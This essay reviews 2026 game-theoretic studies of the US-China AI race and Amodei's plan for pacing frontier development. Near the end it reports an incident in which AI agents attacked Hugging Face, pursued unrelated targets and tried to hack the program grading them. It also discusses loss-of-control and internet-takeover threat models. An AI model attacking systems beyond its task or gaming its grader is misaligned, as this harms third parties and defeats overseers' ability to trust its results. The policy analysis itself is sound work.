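In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 in their main regressions. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

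The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, compared with at most 2.4 units for a single round. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 90% group who always chose Unsafe and won had a 90% chance of losing everything.

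The data supported neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions. They had expected people to be more careful in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. Participants in all three groups often chose Unsafe.

The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from each of the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression coefficients and the paper's discussion indicate that people took more risks when the maximum was 10%, as one would expect, but a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

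After these disappointing results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The strongest was that players responded to their rival's last move. In the fullest regression, a player who had just chosen Safe, at an average race position, had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

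The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each additional step they were behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After both players had chosen Unsafe, the coefficients point slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

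The experiment provides little evidence about how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm both countries. Unlike the online participants, who played about ten rounds, governments can negotiate, consult experts and inspect what a rival has built.

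Still, states could plausibly respond to a rival's move in this way, as they do in a security dilemma. There is also a precedent for a state accepting more danger under competitive pressure. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear launch decisions, and suggest that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to hand such decisions to AI.

### Going faster than anyone would jointly choose

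A laboratory can keep all its precautions and still increase the danger by moving too fast for safety research to keep up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three American laboratories as they go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all follow the research pace that is best for them jointly, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%.

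Two incentives make the three laboratories go faster than is best for them as a group. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives a month earlier improves its odds of winning only by lowering the other two's odds. Second, a catastrophe would destroy what all three have built, but each laboratory counts only its own share of that loss, so it ignores two-thirds of the expected loss from its own speed.

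Gan expresses both incentives as a hurdle, the amount of danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept the delay. For N laboratories it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. Under a common rule the hurdle is just r, or 0.25%, because one laboratory's gain in the contest is another's loss. A racing laboratory therefore rejects delays that would benefit the three as a group, unless they remove 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires.

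| Arrangement | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three laboratories racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories, best common delay of up to 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Three laboratories, with no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| Three laboratories, best common pace | 69 | 6% |

The contest accounts for an average of 65% of the gap between 75% and 6%, but its share depends on which change is made first. Removing the prize for speed first closes about 91% of the gap. If the laboratories first take full account of the danger they create, removing the prize then closes only about 39% of it.

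Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set κ so that racing laboratories would behave that way. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan assumed a fast race and calculated how strong the contest would have to be to explain it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the contest's average share of the gap would fall to 44%.

The 69 months are also less realistic than they look. To go that slowly, the laboratories would almost stop making AI more capable, devoting only 0.06% of their computing power to it. They accept this partly because the calculation omits the revenue they would earn along the way and the benefits to their customers. The best common delay of up to a year is closer to a policy someone might adopt, and it still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points on Gan's assumptions.

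Requiring more safety research has a limited effect, because the laboratories respond by doing more capability research too. If all three had to raise their safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, they would also raise their capability share from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan sees the same problem in the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so the companies still have an incentive to go faster.

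China plays no part in Gan's model. The three American laboratories race against one another, and would do so even if Beijing stopped all work on advanced AI. To the extent that real companies do the same, some of the danger from speed does not come from the rivalry with China, and an American rule could reduce that danger without Chinese agreement. The main argument against such a rule would then be its effect on the American lead.

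### When competitors slow down by themselves

Competition doesn't always prevent restraint, since a catastrophe would hurt the companies too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. Danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster.

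- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint by both is impossible.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and perpetual racing cannot.

In the middle range, both firms would earn more by pacing together, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, λ = 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Starting level with safety, each firm's expected profits are worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, a loss of about 14%. The width of the range is (1 − g)β, so the range disappears if one firm's progress doesn't hurt the other, and it narrows as safety research speeds up.

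Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, the rival can race in private and build a lead before the firm responds. With g at 0.5, six months of concealment would give the rival a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if firms see each other's progress soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect of secrecy, and the results differ because firms in the newer model can respond to what they see. AI development takes years and allows many responses, so the newer model is the better guide on this point. Its result is also a reason to let outside evaluators see unreleased AI systems.

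Visibility does not always make a race safer, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes, and with very little trust they always do. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

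In the same paper, competition pushes technology less far when firms see each other's decisions immediately. In one example, two manufacturers can lower their costs by improving their technology. A firm whose rival never advanced would stop at a technology level of 0.511, while two competitors would stop at 0.588 at most, or 15% further. At the example's constant disaster rate of 0.5, this raises the chance of disaster before they stop from 23% to 25%.

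The effect of competition should be judged against two firms choosing a common pace to maximize their joint profit, not against one firm with a stagnant rival. At the start of the example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 1, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.5. If both advance together, each gains only 0.5, which is no more than the disaster rate, and the gain shrinks as they continue. Firms maximizing joint profit would therefore not start at all, so competition raises the chance of disaster from zero to between 23% and 25%. The joint optimum leaves out what customers would gain, as in Gan's model, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the two firms, so the best pace for society could be faster or slower.

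Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Governments should find restraint easier than firms do in one respect, since they are supposed to count harm to their citizens as well as lost profits. But a government responds only to danger it believes in. A government that shared Trump's view would treat λ as close to zero and race whatever China did, while one that shared Hegseth's might still slow down if it came to expect China to do the same.

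## When racing serves a country's own interest

The four premises describe two countries choosing at the same time whether to race or pause. If China will race anyway, racing is in America's interest, because pausing would give China the lead, and by premises 3 and 4 that would be worse than the added danger of racing.

None of the premises covers what the United States should do if China paused, because under premise 1 China won't pause. That case still matters, since it determines whether an agreement to pause could last.

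### Two versions of the payoff table

People who think nobody can stop the race usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this description but illustrate it with the payoffs below, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China pauses | China races |
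|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both paused. An agreement to pause would not last, because each country would gain by breaking it.

Changing one payoff turns this into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The payoff for racing alone has to fall below the payoff for a mutual pause, and here it falls from 4 to 2.5.

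| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **US races** | 2.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries pause, neither now gains by breaking the agreement. But if both race, neither gains by stopping alone, so the race can also continue. Each country's best choice depends on the probability, t, that it thinks the other will pause. Pausing is worth 3t and racing is worth 2.5t + 2(1 − t), so pausing is better only if t is above 80%.

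A country needs much less trust in its rival to justify pausing if racing is much worse than mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and pausing alone 0. With those payoffs, a country should pause if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will pause too.

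The United States' entries in the column where China races are the same in both tables, so someone who is certain of premise 1 should want to race in either game. The trust dilemma is an answer to a different claim, that even two governments that wanted to stop could not, because each would always do better by cheating.

### How much racing alone is worth

Whether a country gains by cheating depends on how much accelerating improves its chance of winning and how much danger that adds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, gives a simple formula for this. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting risk reduction. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability x,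 less than a half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma when c is larger than that. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The extra speed is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If neither country accelerates, each can expect 6. Accelerating alone is worth 7 if c is 1, so cheating pays. If c is 3, it is worth only 5, and cheating doesn't pay.

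In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, however large c is, because one accelerating country is assumed to create as much danger as two, so staying out would not reduce the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their model. It matters because if a second racer makes the race more dangerous, a country can sometimes protect itself by staying out.

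They also assume that c does not depend on the size of the prize. Suppose instead that c is a fixed fraction k of A − B. The size of the prize then cancels out, and the condition for a prisoner's dilemma becomes 0.5 − x > k. In the example, a country gains by cheating only if the harm from the danger is less than a quarter of the advantage of being first, however large that advantage is, so high stakes alone give it no reason to race.

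### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman give reasons to expect racing to become more dangerous as the advantage of winning grows. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these two assumptions make racing extremely dangerous in three ways.

War is one of them. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would make their nuclear deterrent useless, they would have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

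- China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress, but its rivals could watch its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spend time on safety.

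Better security doesn't solve the problem, because if China can't keep pace by stealing American work, it has more reason to attack.

The danger from loss of control also increases. An AI system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could threaten its own country if nobody could control it. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to rise very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement or interfere with it. Quick progress leaves little time to test whether control methods that worked on weaker systems still work.

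The last danger, which Amodei also fears, is to American democracy. Whoever controlled such a system would have the same kind of advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China, and a secret, hurried project would give the public little chance to set limits in advance.

A country benefits from winning only if it gets past all three dangers. Katzke and Futerman give no probabilities, but if the chance of getting past each one were 80%, the chance of getting past all three would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

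Katzke and Futerman argue most effectively against people who, like Aschenbrenner, expect superintelligence to decide everything. Their argument has less force against someone who wants only an ordinary economic and military lead, and they agree that a country can pursue general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The danger of war also depends on Chinese leaders believing that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and there is little public evidence that they believe this now.

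Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that cares above all about survival could still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US government considers those outcomes equally bad, building carries a 10% chance of disaster and waiting carries a 20% chance, so it builds. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to 5%, waiting would be safer.

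### How bad loss of control has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May, try to calculate how bad loss of control must be before countries choose to pause. Their model has five main quantities:

- The lead, Δ, is 0 if the countries are equal.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how easily the country that is behind can win anyway.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
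- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both countries. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and loss of control is worth −C.
- The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction.

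If both countries make the same choice, the country ahead by Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in lead. This equals the risk because the model, like that of Armstrong and colleagues, trades safety for speed one for one. With σ at 0.1, a country that races while an equal rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning.

Each country therefore has two thresholds for C. Let L be the probability that it would lose if both countries made the same choice, and let b = 0.15/σ.

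- The cooperation threshold is (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−b)) × L − 1. If C is higher than this, the country pauses when its rival pauses.
- The unilateral threshold is (0.85W/0.15) × (e^b − 1) × L − 1. If C is higher than this, the country pauses even when its rival races.

If W = 1 and σ = 0.1, then b is 1.5. For two equal countries, L is 0.5, the cooperation threshold is about 1.6, and the unilateral threshold is about 8.9. The next table shows what one country can expect at three values of C.

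| Outcome | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. When C is 4, it is a trust dilemma, and either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last. When C is 10, each country prefers to pause whatever its rival does.

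With W at 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C measures how much worse losing control is than defeat, as a multiple of the gap between defeat and victory. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than foreign domination would put C well above 9, while someone who considers them equally bad would put it at 0.

A lead makes a large difference. The table gives the thresholds for several cases, using the same formulas.

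| Situation | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Country ahead by 0.2 | below 0 | 1.35 |
| Country behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Equal countries, σ raised to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal countries, W cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When one country is ahead by 0.2, both race if C is below about 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the follower races. Above 3.6, both pause. The figure of 16.4 does not affect the result because it describes how the follower would respond to a racing leader, and the leader pauses whenever C is above about 1.35.

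The leader pauses in the middle range because doing so makes it much safer and only somewhat less likely to win. If it raced too, it would have an 88% chance of winning, and both countries would face a 15% risk of catastrophe. If it pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62%, but the risk falls to just under 6%, because a catastrophe can then happen only if the follower wins. Once C is above about 1.35, the leader gains more from the lower risk than it loses from the lower chance of winning.

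Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, this supports Aschenbrenner's view that a healthy lead gives a country room to be cautious, but it doesn't show how to get one. The last two rows of the table suggest other ways to make a pause easier. Countries are less tempted to race if they doubt that speed will bring victory, or if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose.

### What "pause" means in the model

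In this model, a country that pauses can still win. When two equal countries both pause, each has a 50% chance of getting superintelligence first, and it arrives with no risk of catastrophe. "Pause" here means developing with full safety and giving up 0.15 in lead. Roussel and colleagues call this a moratorium, but under a real moratorium nobody would win. The model also assumes that a country can get complete safety by giving up a modest amount of lead. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a country cannot choose this option.

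A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, models a real halt, in which nothing changes if neither country builds superintelligence. Suppose winning is worth w, losing is equally bad, and lost control does harm d to both sides with probability q. A country that builds alone expects (1 − q)w − qd. This is negative, and a mutual halt can therefore last, when

q > w/(w + d).

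If lost control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 10%. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, lost control has to be at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The post is partly an answer to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence would not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". By this formula, he would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a series of games could create conditions for cooperation.

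A halt by one country alone is much harder to justify. It is never the better choice in the post's model while there is any chance that the winner keeps control, because the rival's AI is assumed to be just as dangerous as the winner's would be in a race. The answer can change if the rival's AI would be safer without a race. Suppose the risk of losing control is 15% if both countries race, but only 5% if China develops superintelligence alone and can take its time. Stopping alone then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points but gives China a 95% chance of a safe victory. This is better for the United States if 0.10 × d is greater than 0.95 × w, so lost control would have to be more than 9.5 times as bad as losing the race.

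### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

In all these models, countries hold back if the potential catastrophe is large enough, at least if their rivals do too. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two countries close to deploying AGI. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and each country suffers harm D if it is unsafe. In the simplest case, the winner takes the whole prize.

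1. The country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
2. The country that waits expects −(1 − π)D, because its rival deploys and the AI may still fail.
3. The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is in both expressions and cancels out. Deploying first is therefore better whenever V > I/π.
4. Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, however, deployment is worthwhile only if V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

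Tan calls the range between these two values of V the "suicide region". Countries in it rush to deploy an AI that they expect to do more harm than good. If π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 100, countries deploy once V is above 1.25, though they can expect a net gain only if V is above 26.25. A bigger catastrophe widens the region without deterring deployment. If D were 1,000, countries would still deploy once V was above 1.25, but they could expect a net gain only if V was above about 251.

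The harm cancels out only because the rival is certain to deploy if the country waits. Tan says his model begins with the race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race begins. His result therefore assumes premise 1 and cannot be evidence for it.

A little doubt about that assumption makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. If there is a probability t that the rival would also wait, and nobody then deploys, the value at which a country deploys first becomes

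(I + t(1 − π)D)/π.

With the same numbers, it rises from 1.25 to 3.75 if t is 10%, and to 13.75 if t is 50%. Tan argues that a country would have no reason to hurry if monitoring showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy. But if monitoring showed that the rival was close, it could set off a final sprint.

Tan's model gives a more troubling result when each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Being first then has an added value of D × (π_own − π_rival), which he calls the saviour premium. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D at 100, the premium is 10, ten times the cost of deployment, so the country would want to deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. In this model, the governments that fear catastrophe most have the most reason to hurry. American officials who think Chinese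 laboratories are careless may be right, but if Chinese officials think the same about American ones, both countries will rush to deploy for the sake of safety.

One of his remedies is to share the prize. If the loser received half of it, neither side would have any reason to rush. In the example, the loser would need about 49% to remove the incentive to deploy too early, counting the harm to both countries. A smaller share would still help, since 25% would double the value at which countries deploy, from 1.25 to 2.5. But a winner with complete military dominance could refuse to share.

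### Tegmark's suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he contrasts an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, with a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. This differs from Tan's suicide region, where a country that deploys first may still win a real prize, although the gamble is a bad one on average.

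The comparison is literally accurate only if the first superintelligence would almost certainly escape control. If the risk were 15%, the winner would have an 85% chance of keeping control, and would then be much better off than the loser. Racing could still be a mistake for both countries, because the average result is bad if losing control is more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Tegmark's phrase is therefore mainly a prediction that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, and people who think control is likely have no reason to accept it.

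In a real suicide race, a country that stopped would still be destroyed if its rival finished. Tegmark's advice, borrowed from the film *WarGames*, is that the only winning move is not to play, but stopping alone would help only if it led the rival to stop or slow down. A government's best option would be to convince its rival of the danger. A convinced rival would not want to cheat, so an agreement would need much less trust than in an ordinary arms race.

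### What leaders believe

Leaders act on their own estimates of the danger, which may differ greatly from researchers' estimates. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of lost control has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes founded since. These examples show growing concern, but not how leaders would rank a catastrophe against defeat, which is what C measures. The trend also isn't uniform, since Trump dismissed the danger in September 2026.

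A president who took Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" literally would consider defeat about as bad as lost control. His C would be close to 0, and in the model he would race against an equal rival. A president who thought the risk of lost control was only 1% would prefer a mutual halt only if he considered lost control more than 99 times as bad as winning is good. Some heads of AI companies, who don't decide for the country, give much higher figures. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Amodei and Musk for estimates of at least 10%, while Altman has said only that the chance is "not zero".

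One government's disbelief can be enough to keep both countries racing. Suppose the two countries are equal, W is 1, σ is 0.1, and C is 4 for the United States but only 1 for China. China races whatever the United States does, because its C is below 1.6. The United States would pause if China did, but with China racing, it races too because its C is below 8.9. If the United States were ahead by 0.2, it would pause even while China raced, and accept a greater chance of losing. Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries share the same estimate and leave differing beliefs to future work, though differing beliefs seem more likely.

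### Whose interest counts

These games treat each country as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that each country contains many smaller games. An American president's party has to win an election every four years, so it may prefer a visible success now to a lower risk later. Companies also race one another, as in Gan's model.

The people who decide whether to race may also have more to gain than their country does. Katzke and Futerman count concentration of power as a danger to the United States, but it would benefit the few who held the power. A commenter on the forum post mentions a more personal motive. If someone expects superintelligence to cure ageing, building it quickly could determine whether they die of old age or live almost forever. Racing could therefore continue even if it was against both countries' interests.

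Public opinion could have the opposite effect, leading a government that fears voters to slow down sooner than the models predict. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly, according to the same post.

### Games that last more than one round

Real governments make many decisions before AGI arrives, so they can learn from events and respond to what a rival does. Abraham and colleagues therefore also study a repeated game. In each round, AGI has some chance of arriving. If it doesn't, both countries earn a return from the ordinary AI they have built and choose again. A country can promise to develop at the baseline pace as long as its rival does, and to accelerate forever if the rival ever accelerates.

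The earlier example with c at 1 is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every round, and that each gets 1 per round if neither accelerates and 0.5 if both do. A country that accelerates alone gets 1.5, and its rival gets nothing. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 10.6, so both countries keep it. Once the chance reaches 50%, keeping the agreement is no longer the better choice. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

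Aschenbrenner similarly predicted in "Situational Awareness" that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable around the time of superintelligence, because a country that broke out first could gain a permanent advantage. An agreement might even collapse earlier. If both countries knew when cheating would become worthwhile, neither could deter earlier cheating by threatening to accelerate after that point, since both would be accelerating by then anyway. If c were 3 instead of 1, however, cheating would not benefit a country even when AGI was about to arrive. Leaders' beliefs about how dangerous racing is therefore matter most just before AGI arrives.

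An accident could change leaders' minds about that. Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction would not stop a race, because the winner would still take everything. That prediction again depends on each side being certain that the other will deploy. In the other models, an accident could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma if it raised both governments' estimates of the danger, but it might not if it frightened only one of them.

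Governments could also retaliate with sabotage, a worse response than acceleration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to build superintelligence. This threat reduces the benefit of racing alone, even if neither side trusts the other. But companies and governments will probably get better at protecting their most advanced projects. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, missiles might be the only credible threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is worth studying, but they cannot say whether it or an open race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

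## Unilateral, limited and conditional restraint

Governments have more options than racing or pausing, the two choices in most models of an AI race. The United States could slow down by a few months, promise to slow down if China does, sign an agreement with inspections, or threaten to wreck any project that gets too close to superintelligence. These options differ in what they require of China and in how much the United States loses if China doesn't respond.

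Hardly anyone campaigns for America alone to stop developing AI. Even PauseAI, which Scott Alexander considers the most extreme group in the debate, says in published answers quoted by Astral Codex Ten that it is "primarily asking for an international pause", enforced by a treaty that China would also have to sign. Politicians who warn that a moratorium would hand the lead to China are therefore mostly objecting to a unilateral pause, which PauseAI doesn't propose.

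Restraint enforced by the threat of sabotage relies least on goodwill. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described this approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

| Option | What it asks of China | What America loses if China does not respond | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt alone | Nothing | The whole lead in about nine months, then more | Almost nobody |
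| Slow down by no more than the lead | Nothing | Some or all of the lead | Amodei, with broad agreement from Altman and Musk |
| Pledge to slow if China does | A matching slowdown | Almost nothing, because the pledge never takes effect | People who want a mutual pause |
| Verified agreement | A binding limit, and inspection | Little if inspectors catch cheating early, months of lead if they don't | PauseAI; Amodei in principle, though he thinks a full pause unlikely |
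| Threatened sabotage | To stay out of any dash for superintelligence | Its credibility, or the peace if it attacks | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |

The conditional pledge looks attractive because a government gives up nothing by making it. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of good intentions. If both governments make one, each can wait indefinitely for the other to start.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

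*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and Amodei thinks this has made progress drastically faster since the summer of 2026. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

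He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

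1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes accept government supervisors on similar terms. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
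3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China under the last step. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause.

Until there is such an agreement, the American lead limits how much companies can slow down. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises the rule that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. To protect the lead, Amodei wants restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express'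 *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

These measures matter more to the plan than they first appear to, because the present lead is too short for what Amodei wants. ChinaTalk puts China about nine months behind the best unreleased American models. If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, nine months of delay would use up the whole lead. They might instead lose some progress because they had less to copy. If they slipped by a fraction s of every month of American delay, the longest delay before China drew level would be

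9 ÷ (1 − s) months.

If s is one-half, that is 18 months. Keeping a three-month margin would cut it to 12, the bottom of Amodei's range. Nobody knows whether s is that high. Anthropic has predicted that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, about as much time as Amodei wants to spend. His plan therefore gets much of its time for safety from holding China back.

ChinaTalk is more hopeful about unilateral action and concludes that America could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with Beijing. But a government following Amodei's rule would have to know which areas it was leading in. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other had better robots or used AI in more of its factories. He asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will survive the next model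 release. American officials might conclude from a leaderboard that they had six months to spare when China was already ahead in a particular kind of hacking.

Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), struck the same balance. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

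### Slowing down and staying ahead

Amodei's critics disagree about whom the plan helps. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to the slowdown itself and sides with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese commentators see the plan as an attempt to keep their country behind, and they object mainly to the conditions attached to the slowdown.

The plan's terms explain the Chinese reading. The controls on China would apply at once, while America would slow down only as long as it stayed ahead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", so that they have room to pace their development. To a Chinese official, this means that more American work on safety requires China to be further behind.

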